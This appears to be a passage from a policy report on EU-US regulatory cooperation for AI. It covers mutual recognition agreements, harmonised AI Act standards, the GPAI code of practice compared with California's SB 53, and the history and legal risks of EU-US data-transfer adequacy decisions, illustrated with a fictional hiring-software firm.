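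The agreement required OSHA to rely on European authorities for visits to European laboratories. OSHA insisted on making the visits itself, charged for them from October 2000, and rejected applications that were incomplete or not in English. The European Commission considered this a breach. Correia de Brito and colleagues think a cooperative joint committee could have solved problems such as translation, but the committee in this sector hardly cooperated. OSHA has kept its system since then, and in 2010 it also declined to let suppliers vouch for these products themselves (*Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity*).

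The EU and the US disagreed about how much checking medical devices needed. The EU let makers of low-risk devices declare their own compliance, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to keep control even of those. The two sides extended a three-year trial period by two years but never completed the activities meant to build confidence. An FDA official said the agency would not compromise its health mission for the sake of the trade balance, and the agency also complained that it had too little money for the extra work.

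The FDA was just as cautious about medicine factories. It wanted to examine every EU country's inspectorate before relying on any of them, and this part of the agreement was not put into practice for years. Canada evaluated the same 15 inspectorates within its own trial period, so the task was manageable for a willing regulator.

Congress gave the FDA clearer authority in 2012 to rely on foreign inspections. From 2014, FDA staff observed European inspectorates auditing one another. The agency also had a stronger motive, because more of America's medicines now came from Asia, and it could send more inspectors there if it stopped repeating European inspections. It accepted the first eight European inspectorates in November 2017 and those of every member state by July 2019.

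Marine equipment was much easier because both sides already followed the same requirements, set by the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency. This allowed them to agree in 2004 to accept 49 types of ship's equipment approved under each other's systems, which goes further than an ordinary MRA.

Pelkmans and de Brito (2015), in *Transatlantic MRAs*, calculate that the successful parts of the 1998 agreement covered only about a fifth of the exports at stake. The European Commission had already decided in 2004 that mutual recognition agreements between countries with very different rules were not worth the effort, and that it should conclude no more of them with the United States. It also noted that a political agreement cannot guarantee the cooperation of an independent agency.

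The medicine inspections suggest that the Commission was a little too pessimistic, since an independent agency did eventually cooperate. But more than 20 years passed between the signing of the agreement and the acceptance of the last inspectorate.

### What Article 39 allows

According to the European Commission's *Article 39*, the EU may authorise an assessor in another country to do the work of a notified body under the AI Act if the EU has an agreement with that country. The assessor must meet the act's requirements for notified bodies, such as independence and technical competence, or offer an equivalent level of compliance. An explanatory passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* supports mutual recognition of assessment results wherever the assessor is located, and encourages the Commission to pursue agreements on it.

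No agreement appears to use Article 39 yet. An agreement with the United States would be legally simple to create, because the 1998 agreement lets the two sides add a sector by exchanging letters. The addition would take effect 30 days after both had completed their own procedures. Experience with OSHA and the FDA showed that getting regulators to cooperate afterwards is harder.

The parts of the agreement that already work offer a useful precedent for software. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, explains in *U.S.-EU MRA and the U.S.–EEA EFTA States Mutual Recognition Agreements* how American laboratories can become notified bodies under EU law on radio equipment. It examines their applications, nominates them to the Commission and monitors them afterwards. Its checklists now include the EU's cybersecurity requirements for connected devices.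 NIST's list of approved bodies, *RE Directive 2014/53/EU*, includes a laboratory in Florida that can assess whether a device protects the network. An American company can therefore already have part of a product's digital security certified for Europe in the United States.

This does not authorise the Florida laboratory to assess AI. Even if the EU extended the authorisation to AI, the laboratory would probably have little AI work, because the AI Omnibus removed many radio products from the high-risk category. AI medical devices would be a more valuable market, but the medical part of the 1998 agreement has been inactive since 2003. The agreement never covered machinery.

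### How much would an AI agreement save?

Rankwell, the fictional maker of hiring software, would save nothing under an MRA because it signs its own declaration of conformity, and the 1998 agreement explicitly does not affect such declarations. The same applies to companies that sell software for credit scoring or grading exams. An MRA cannot reduce the cost of finding European training data or redesigning a product, which is most of what the AI Act requires of these companies.

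Companies that do need a notified body would save a modest amount. These are mainly makers of biometric systems, until harmonised standards are available, and of regulated products such as medical devices. Renda and colleagues estimated that an outside assessment costs €16,800 to €23,000. If competition from American assessors cut that by a quarter, a company would save €4,200 to €5,750, but its other compliance costs would stay the same.

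The company might also get its certificate sooner, which could be worth more than the lower fee. The EU has had long waits for certification before. In 2023 it postponed the deadlines for certifying many medical devices under its newer rules, to as late as the end of 2028, partly because it had too few notified bodies. American assessors would add capacity, which would also help European AI companies if those companies were allowed to use them.

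Software companies need a nearby laboratory less than boat builders or toy makers do, because a notified body in Munich can test an American system over the internet. The AI Act also lets notified bodies use subcontractors and subsidiaries, as long as the provider agrees and the notified body remains responsible. A European notified body could therefore have some of the work done in the United States without a treaty.

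After 1998, American boat builders similarly preferred to keep working with the European bodies that already knew their products, even though a new agreement would have let American laboratories certify their boats for Europe. Correia de Brito and colleagues conclude that MRAs mostly help new or occasional exporters, which have no such relationships. They also point out that MRAs are easiest to arrange for lightly regulated products, where companies need them least.

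### No American certificate to offer in return

The lack of a federal AI law does not rule out an MRA, because American laboratories would apply European rules. The boats are a precedent for this too. The two sides included them in the agreement even though the EU required a certificate for them and the US Coast Guard let builders certify their own.

The United States would, however, need an authority to choose and supervise its AI assessors. NIST could probably do this, because it has done the same job for telecoms since the 1998 agreement began. The job would be harder for AI, because the harmonised standards are not finished and two competent assessors could reach different conclusions about the same system. If the United States stopped funding the supervision, the EU could suspend its obligations, because the agreement allows this when a partner no longer has authorities able to carry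 it out.

Reciprocity is a bigger problem. An American maker of face-recognition software could use the agreement to enter Europe, but a European rival would gain nothing from it, because selling such software in the United States requires no federal certificate. New York City does require audits of hiring tools, but employers can already choose any independent auditor, including a European one, so the agreement would not help European firms there either.

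The EU faced a similar imbalance in the 1990s and tried to correct it by adding electrical safety, medical devices and medicines, where its own companies were competitive. All three sectors ran into trouble because the American regulators did not want to give up control. If the EU asked for something outside AI in exchange for accepting American AI assessors, the whole agreement could again depend on an agency with little interest in AI or trade.

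### Who decides whether a system is fair?

A telecoms laboratory can measure a radio signal and compare it with a limit, but someone assessing AI has to make a less precise judgement. Suppose a face-recognition system fails to recognise 1% of people with light skin and 3% of people with dark skin. A laboratory in Ohio could measure both rates just as well as a laboratory in Munich. But whether the difference is acceptable depends on what the system is for, what happens to the people it fails to recognise, and how European law protects them.

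Consumer groups objected to handing over such decisions long before the AI Act. The Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue, a coalition of these groups, argued in its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) that governments should never use mutual recognition for decisions to approve a product. It objected particularly to the medical device part of the 1998 agreement because that part transferred public duties to private organisations abroad. It also feared that such agreements would make it harder for either side to improve its rules later.

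The objection to private assessors is weaker for the AI Act, because the EU already relies on them at home. Distance is a more serious concern, since European authorities cannot easily inspect an assessor in the United States and would depend on NIST to do it. Mutual recognition has not frozen the rules for radio equipment, where the EU added cybersecurity requirements that American laboratories had to learn. For boats, however, the EU's new noise and emission rules ended recognition.

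The two sides could reduce these problems by recognising only test results. The telecoms part of the 1998 agreement lists testing and certification as separate tasks. For AI, an American laboratory could similarly measure a system's error rates, and a European notified body could decide whether they were acceptable. This would save less than full recognition, but the EU would not have to let a foreign company decide what counts as discrimination. The two sides would probably have to leave out systems for police and immigration authorities, since the EU does not let even its own notified bodies assess those.

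### What would a wider agreement be worth?

The EU might ask for a mutual recognition agreement (MRA) on machinery in return for accepting American AI assessors. Orgalim (2023), which represents European technology manufacturers, called for an MRA on machinery and electrical equipment after the EU and the United States promised in December 2022 to explore more cooperation in this area. Writing for the Brussels think tank ECIPE, Guinea and colleagues estimated what such an agreement could achieve.

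| | If trade costs fall by 2% | If trade costs fall by 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra US exports to the EU | $11 billion | $32.5 billion |
| Extra EU exports to the US | $13.8 billion | $42.2 billion |
| Lost Chinese exports to both | $6.5 billion | $19.4 billion |

The total increase for the EU and the United States would be about 13% of their $192 billion trade in these goods if costs fell by 2%, and 39% if costs fell by 6%. But Guinea and colleagues assumed these cost cuts. Their model calculates how trade would respond to lower costs, and cannot show whether an MRA would lower them that much.

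The higher figure, a 6% reduction in costs, looks much too optimistic. Guinea and colleagues cite an estimate that all the differences between European and American standards add 6.5% to the cost of trade in electrical machinery. An MRA would have to remove nearly all of this added cost while leaving the rules unchanged. Correia de Brito and colleagues find that most of the cost comes from differences in the rules, which an ordinary MRA does not change. The lower figure is more plausible, although even this would require savings on every machine the two sides trade, including those that manufacturers may already certify themselves.

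Studies of existing mutual recognition agreements generally find that they increase trade. The European Commission cites increases in exports of 15 to 40%. Correia de Brito and colleagues also find a positive effect but consider the evidence fairly weak, because hardly anyone records how often companies use the agreements or how much they save. These findings don't cover AI. For European machinery makers, even a 2% saving would be small compared with the 15% tariff they may face.

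### What governments have promised since 2025

In their joint statement of August 2025, the EU and the United States committed to making conformity assessment easier in additional industrial sectors, but they did not name AI among them. They also said they intended to recognise each other's car standards. That would go much further than an MRA, because each side would be accepting the other's rules.

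The plan for cars raises a problem that would also arise for AI when one side has no rule. The United States has no federal safety standard specifically for driver-assistance software like Tesla's. The EU could treat the absence of an American standard as permission to sell, which would have let Tesla skip its 18 months of testing in the Netherlands, or it could keep its own requirements wherever the United States has none, in which case recognition would not have helped Tesla. For hiring software, the EU would likewise have to give up its requirements for American products or leave Rankwell with no benefit from recognition.

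Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan in 2025 or 2026 for transatlantic recognition of AI certificates. In the closest recent work, *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, Calcara (2026) writes that a grand agreement on AI looks unfeasible for now, because American policy is unpredictable and European governments disagree about China. He recommends smaller steps, including regular talks and joint assessments of security risks. These would not produce certificates, but they could help officials learn how their counterparts test AI.

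AI medical devices would be the most sensible place to start. Companies on both sides need approval for many of them, so both could gain, and the FDA and the European notified bodies already assess such products. The potential savings are also larger than for other AI, because companies sometimes have to repeat clinical trials, according to ECIPE's *Addressing the Regulatory Divergences in the Medical Devices Sector* (2016). The same paper describes earlier attempts to align the two systems as largely fruitless, so regulators would have to build trust before governments made any commitments. For medicine factories, this took about five years, from the first observed audits until the United States had accepted every member state. If regulators began joint audits of AI device makers in 2027 and worked at the same pace, they would finish in about 2032.

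## Can shared technical standards narrow the gap?

Shared technical standards could reduce the adaptation cost that remains under mutual recognition by letting a company use one design and one set of procedures on both sides of the Atlantic. This has hardly begun for high-risk AI. The EU decided that the leading international standard does not fit the AI Act, and it is still waiting for most of its own standards. The two sides' rules for the most advanced models are much more alike, so a company can use one safety document to meet most of the requirements on both sides.

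### How Europe makes a harmonised standard

The AI Act requires Rankwell to manage risks and use representative data, but it leaves the technical detail to standards. The Commission starts the process by requesting standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. It made its first request for AI in May 2023 and replaced it in 2025, once the act was law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ten areas the request covers, which include data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

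A joint committee called JTC 21 writes the drafts. Experts join it through their national standards bodies, and outsiders can comment on a draft during a public enquiry. The national bodies then normally hold a final vote. Commission officials attend the meetings and explain the law, but they do not vote or write the text.

The Commission checks whether a finished standard reflects the act and, if it does, lists it in the EU's Official Journal, which creates the presumption of conformity. An authority that doubts the compliance of a company following the standard then has to prove its case. The European Parliament and the member states can still object to a listed standard, and the Commission may respond by restricting or withdrawing the listing.

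Rankwell may comply with the rules without following a harmonised standard, but it would then have to convince the authorities that its own method is good enough. A small foreign company has more reason than most to avoid this.

### One standard listed, most still late

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish their AI standards by August 2025, but Euronews (2025) reported in April that the work would continue into 2026. Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

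In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that they asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of experts who were already active. They also allowed the committee to skip the final vote on a draft that did well in its public enquiry. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version. Companies could therefore get a standard sooner, but might have to adjust to a revised one soon afterwards.

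EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first standard listed in the Official Journal. The Commission's decision listing it took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The listing is useful to Rankwell because a quality management system was the most expensive item in the estimate by Renda and colleagues.

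The other standards were at very different stages in July 2026, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) show.

| Subject | Standard | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Listed in October 2026 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Public enquiry over, committee working through comments |
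| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry until 30 July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public enquiry until 30 July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public enquiry until 20 August 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Public enquiry planned for September 2026 |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | Public enquiry planned for September 2026 |
| Transparency, human oversight, conformity assessment | prEN 18229-2, 18229-3, 18285 | In development |

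EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its public enquiry to its listing. If the bias and data standards began their enquiries in September 2026 as planned and take equally long, the Commission will list them in about September 2027. Rankwell needs these two standards most, and would have them less than three months before the rules for hiring software apply. Until the standards are listed, it can work from the drafts, but it may have to repeat some tests.

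The AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would help companies understand the law but would not create a presumption of conformity.

### What counts as a risk?

Many American companies already use ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to help them manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes how a company should organise its oversight of AI. An independent auditor can certify that the company follows it. The NIST framework, published in January 2023, is free and voluntary, and there is no official certificate for following it.

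These documents and the AI Act define risk differently. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the effect of uncertainty, which a company assesses against its own objectives for AI. The NIST framework combines the likelihood of an event with the size of its consequences, which can be good or bad. The AI Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, and its high-risk rules concern harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

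ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to assess how an AI system could affect individuals and society, and the NIST framework covers harm to people, organisations and the environment. But both let the company decide how much risk it will tolerate.

Suppose Rankwell finds that its tool gives lower scores to applicants with gaps in their employment. It expects the resulting complaints to cost €20,000 a year, while redesigning the tool would cost €100,000. Under ISO/IEC 42001, Rankwell must consider the applicants and record its reasoning, but it could leave the tool unchanged if its own criteria and the law allowed that. It would have the same choice under the NIST framework. The AI Act requires Rankwell to reduce the risk through better design as far as is technically feasible, and any remaining risk must be acceptable. Rankwell could not justify leaving the tool unchanged by showing that a redesign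 would cost more than the complaints.

EN 18286 builds on the act's approach, and its term "quality" means compliance with the act, as Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. CEN-CENELEC's draft of the standard, *prEN 18286*, lists identifying the applicable legal requirements among the first tasks. A separate standard will provide the detailed method for managing risks.

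### Why an ISO certificate is not enough

The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could support the EU AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said it had found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of each management system. It ruled the standard unsuitable and requested a new one. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a company no presumption of conformity with the act.

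The certificate also covers the organisation rather than its product. A company can hold regular audits and keep excellent records while selling a tool that discriminates. EN 18286 has the same limitation, because following it creates a presumption only that Rankwell's quality management system meets the act, not that its rankings are fair. Following it also doesn't exempt makers of biometric systems from using a notified body, since for that exemption they need standards on the product requirements, such as accuracy and data quality.

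A certified company still has a head start, because it already has internal audits, document control and people responsible for AI. *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements* (Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis, 2024) describes a way to find out how much such a company could reuse. The method breaks the act and the ISO texts into single requirements and links those that match. It can also reveal partial matches, for example where the law requires something that the standard only recommends. The paper suggests that such comparisons could support future equivalence agreements. That seems plausible for record-keeping, but governments would still have to resolve any disagreements about acceptable risk that a comparison revealed.

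JTC 21, the committee writing the EU's AI standards, declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). CEN has a long-standing agreement with ISO that lets it adopt international standards in full, and the Commission says it prefers to use them where they fit. The WTO duty to use international standards probably did not prevent JTC 21's decision, because the duty does not cover unsuitable standards.

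Bitkom, the association of German digital companies, asked the EU in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards* to draw on existing industry practice wherever possible and to delay the high-risk rules by 24 months. Companies using stand-alone systems received a 16-month delay. Bitkom is right that separate standards cost exporters money, but adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged would have let companies set their own limits on risks to other people.

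American states have been more willing to rely on the existing documents. Colorado's original AI act pointed companies to ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as guides to reasonable risk management. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 can protect a company that finds and fixes its own violation, provided the company substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI. American companies therefore have good reasons to use the NIST framework at home, even though it does not satisfy EU requirements.

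The two sides may also move further apart. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation, and climate change from its framework. Discrimination is one of the main harms the AI Act is meant to prevent.

### Should standards bodies settle questions of rights?

AI standards can affect people's rights in a way that a standard for the distance between a plug's pins does not. A standard on bias, for example, may influence which applicants a hiring tool rejects. The European Ombudsman noted in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights. Critics object that private organisations should not make such choices.

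The inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business influence on EU policy. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the drafting and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. The US government has made nearly the opposite complaint, that European standards bodies give American companies little say. Both could be partly right, because a large American company with European subsidiaries can send experts through several national bodies, while Rankwell has no European office and nobody to send.

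In its defence, the Commission pointed to its own review of each standard and to the right of Parliament and the member states to object. It also cited a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. That figure is weak evidence because it comes from a questionnaire within the committee, and the Commission holds no official statistics. The EU does fund some outside groups, including the consumer association ANEC, which receives an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds.

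On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of the standards, but encourages it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

This answers the procedural complaint better than the deeper one. Under the Commission's checklist, standards should be clear and have reproducible tests that leave no room for arbitrary choices. For bias, the easiest way to do that would be to set a number, such as a maximum difference between the success rates of men and women, but then a private committee would decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable. If the standard sets no number, companies will decide for themselves, at least until an authority or court disagrees.

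A single number would also be unsuitable for some uses. Hernandez and colleagues give the example of speech recognition that misunderstands certain accents. An error rate that is tolerable in a school assessment could be fatal when someone calls an ambulance.

Standards could instead specify how to measure bias and leave legislators, authorities and courts to decide what is acceptable, the same division of labour as in the recognition of test results. Rankwell could then run one set of tests for both markets, even if the two governments never agreed on how large a difference to allow.

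### What governments have agreed

The EU and the United States began working on common measurement through the Trade and Technology Council, which they set up in 2021. In December 2022 the council published a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management, in which it promised shared terms, cooperation in international standards bodies and joint monitoring of risks. Officials produced a list of 65 AI terms in May 2023 and a revised edition in April 2024. The council does not appear to have held a ministerial meeting since then.

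A shared vocabulary helps experts understand each other, but the list had no legal force, and the AI Act kept its own definitions. The roadmap did not produce a common test or a standard that both sides accept.

NIST has also published tables, called crosswalks, that match its framework with other documents. Some cover ISO standards and guidance from Japan and Singapore. The crosswalk that includes EU law dates from January 2023, so it uses the Commission's proposal instead of the final act, and it matches only broad qualities such as fairness and security. Rankwell could use it for general orientation but not to prove compliance.

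More standards would not necessarily help. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a collection of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and argues that companies struggle to know which ones to follow. Google's charitable arm paid for the report, and Google would benefit from simpler rules, but small companies probably suffer more from the confusion than Google does.

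Cooperation on testing has gone further. In November 2024 the United States, the EU and eight other countries launched a network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that study and test advanced models. Members have since tested some models together to compare their methods. In late 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", which suits an American administration that dislikes talk of AI safety. The results of joint tests do not count as conformity assessment in any country, but the tests let officials learn whether they can trust each other's work.

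The United States did not join the most recent political agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. American companies can therefore cooperate with European governments when their own government does not take part, but their signatures do not bind American regulators.

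### Who signed the EU code for general-purpose models?

The rules for the most advanced models rely on a code of practice instead of harmonised standards. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter, which contains ten commitments, applies only to models with systemic risk.

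Signing the code is voluntary. Developers can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but it does not create a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission says only harmonised standards provide. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, while other companies must explain how they comply and can expect more requests for information.

The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The large Chinese developers were absent. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act. Meta still had to comply with the law, but it gave up a convenient way to prove that it did.

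### Can one safety document serve Brussels and California?

California's SB 53, which is already in force, covers much of the same ground as the code's safety and security chapter.

| Subject | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Send it to the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary if this is needed to limit risk | Publish it, leaving out trade secrets and security details |
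| Risks | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, and others the developer identifies | The same kinds of weapons, cyberattacks or serious crimes by an unsupervised model, and loss of control, if the damage could be catastrophic |
| Release of a model | Give the AI Office a detailed report | Publish a report that summarises the risk assessment |
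| Outside evaluators | Required, with some exceptions | Disclose how far the developer used them |
| Responsibility | Assign four defined roles | Describe internal governance |
| Serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Review of the framework | At least once a year | At least once a year, and publish major changes within 30 days |

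In most rows, a developer that follows the code will already have done most of what California requires. The four roles are an example. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists them as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company could give oversight to a board committee, make a senior manager the owner of each risk, have a central team handle support and monitoring, and leave assurance to its internal auditors. It could describe the same arrangement in its Californian framework, because SB 53 does not prescribe a different one.

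The two laws overlap only partly. A campaign that used a model to manipulate millions of voters would be a systemic risk under the code, but would probably fall outside SB 53 unless it also led to deaths, injuries or enormous financial damage. If thieves copied a model but nobody was hurt, the developer would have five days to tell the AI Office and would probably not have to tell California. SB 53 adds its own requirement that large developers regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

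The biggest practical difference is that the Californian framework is public, while the AI Office receives its version in confidence. A developer can therefore tell the AI Office exactly which safeguards failed in testing. Publishing the full European version could help attackers, and the public version might leave out details the AI Office needs.

The sensible solution is for a developer to write one common text with two additions. The developer would publish the common text, which would cover the dangerous abilities it tests for, the results that would make it delay a release, and its safeguards. The first addition would be a confidential supplement for the AI Office with technical details and an assessment of manipulation. The second would be a summary for California on internal use. The EU and California versions must agree, because SB 53 penalises false or misleading statements about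 catastrophic risk and a regulator could compare them.

This would save companies far more than the standards for high-risk systems can save Rankwell, but most of the savings would go to a few very large companies that could easily afford to do the work twice.

California also has a limited way to accept another government's rule in place of its own. SB 53 lets the state designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict, and developers that follow it then comply with that part of the state law. The provision does not cover European rules. If California extended it to the EU code, one incident report could satisfy both, without either side changing its requirements for developers.

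## Would an arrangement like those for personal data work for AI?

The EU can already let personal data go to the United States on the basis of American companies' promises, which an American agency enforces. Rankwell's customers would need this or a similar permission, because the hiring tool runs on American servers and recruiters in Munich would be sending applicants' CVs there. A similar arrangement for high-risk AI looks unpromising. If the promises matched the AI Act's requirements, Rankwell would save little, and if they were less demanding, the EU would struggle to justify them to its own companies. The most obvious American enforcer has also lost its legal independence from the president.

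### How an adequacy decision works

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts the transfer of personal data to other countries. Under Article 45, the European Commission can lift the restriction for a country, a sector or an international organisation by issuing an adequacy decision. The test, according to Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge*, is whether the recipient's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, so a country does not have to copy the GDPR. The Commission looks at the country's privacy rules, its intelligence agencies' access to data, the remedies open to Europeans, and whether an independent authority supervises compliance.

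Britain changed its data law in 2025, so the Commission had to check whether British protection was still good enough. IDPC's *EU gives green light to UK's DUAA adequacy* (2025), from Malta's data protection authority, describes the steps and who took part. The Commission published a favourable draft that July and asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, for an opinion. The European Parliament also reviewed the draft, but only the member states could block it.

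The Commission must review each decision at least every four years and follow developments in between. If protection falls below the required level, the Commission must amend, suspend or repeal the decision. It has never done this with a decision on the United States. The EU's Court of Justice annulled both American arrangements that have ended.

An adequacy decision is one-sided, because the EU removes its own restriction and the United States has no similar general restriction to remove in return. The decisions on the United States are also narrower than most, covering only companies that sign up, because the country had no general federal privacy law that the Commission could assess. A company certifies to the US Department of Commerce that it will follow a set of privacy principles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can then treat a broken promise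 as deception. Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that more than 3,700 companies and other organisations were taking part in November 2026.

### Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield

The first American arrangement, Safe Harbor, began in 2000. Each company promised to tell people how it used their data, keep the data secure and let people see it, but US national security requirements overrode these promises. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how much data American agencies were collecting, some of it from large internet companies.

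Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then complained to the Irish privacy authority that Facebook was sending his data to a country where these agencies could access it. The authority refused to investigate because the Commission had already found Safe Harbor adequate. The case reached the Court of Justice, which annulled the Commission's decision in October 2015 because the Commission had not shown that American law kept surveillance within limits, and Europeans had no way to challenge the surveillance in court. The judges also held that a national authority must examine such complaints even when an adequacy decision exists.

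Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbor in July 2016. It gave companies stricter duties when they passed data on to others, and added a yearly joint review. American officials promised in writing to limit surveillance, and the State Department appointed an ombudsperson to handle Europeans' complaints about it. In July 2020 the Court of Justice annulled Privacy Shield as well, as a result of Schrems's continuing case against Facebook. The court found that American surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not independent of the government and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

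The Data Privacy Framework followed in July 2023, after President Biden had signed an order limiting surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate and the Justice Department had created a Data Protection Review Court whose decisions bind the agencies. Ordinary American courts were not an option because they require plaintiffs to show an actual injury, and people rarely learn that an agency has read their messages. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, Schrems's campaign group, noyb, calls the framework largely a copy of its predecessors. That is a fair description of the companies' promises, but less so of the remedies against surveillance, since the ombudsperson under the previous framework had no power comparable to the court's.

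Christakis, Propp and Swire emphasise in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* that surveillance was the reason for both annulments. The Court of Justice has never ruled on whether the FTC adequately enforces companies' promises.

The annulments left companies without an American framework for almost four of the past 26 years. Most could still send data under standard contractual clauses, contract terms approved by the Commission. Christakis and colleagues note that most transfers to the United States already use these clauses.

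### Will the third arrangement last?

The Data Privacy Framework survived its first court challenge on 3 September 2025. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, had argued that the American review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval. The General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, rejected both arguments. It found that the rules for appointing and removing the review court's judges made them independent enough, and held that they could check bulk collection afterwards. It assessed the Commission's decision on the facts of July 2023, so it did not take into account anything President Trump did later.

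Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice of the European Union on 31 October 2025, asking it to set aside the judgment and annul the adequacy decision, according to the court's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025). ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026) reports that Microsoft has since joined the case on the Commission's side. The court had not ruled by 19 November 2026.

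The appeal could fail on a technicality. EU Law Analysis (2025) explains that someone who challenges an EU decision directly, as Latombe did, must show that it affects him personally. The General Court did not decide whether Latombe met this requirement, so the Court of Justice still could. Schrems avoided the requirement in his earlier cases because an Irish court referred the questions to the Court of Justice. In August 2026, he told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that his lawyers were drafting a new challenge, but he had not filed it by 19 November, Duball reports.

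Two American bodies on which the framework depends have changed. One is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog for the intelligence agencies that is supposed to review how the government handles Europeans' complaints. Trump fired its three Democratic members in January 2025. A judge found two of the dismissals illegal that May (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025), but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July (D.C. Circuit, 2025). The board needs three members for a quorum and still had only one in April 2026 (Nextgov, *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026). The appeal was apparently undecided in mid-November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to side with the fired members.

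Travis LeBlanc, one of those members, told Just Security that European confidence in the framework had depended substantially on the board's independent reports. The board, known as PCLOB, has had little to report on so far. It wrote in November 2025 that the complaints system had received one qualifying complaint since July 2023.

The change at the FTC is more relevant to AI. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will. The European Commission's adequacy decision says the president can remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, which is no longer true. Noyb counts 259 references to the FTC in the adequacy decision. It argues that the EU treaties require independent supervision of privacy and that the European Commission should withdraw the decision.

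The European Data Protection Board's *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) was more cautious. It called independent supervision a key element of adequacy and asked the Commission to assess the ruling closely. The law firm Skadden's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (Dvoretzky, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) warned that the ruling could make an annulment more likely.

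Christakis and colleagues, who supported the design of the Data Protection Review Court from the start, argue that the court is safe. The Supreme Court limited what Congress may do to protect officials from dismissal, but a Justice Department regulation protects the review court's judges, and the government must obey its own regulations while they remain in force. Noyb objects that Trump can change the order behind the court at any moment. The two arguments are compatible, because a rule can bind the government until the government repeals it. Christakis and colleagues leave open whether the FTC is still independent enough to supervise companies.

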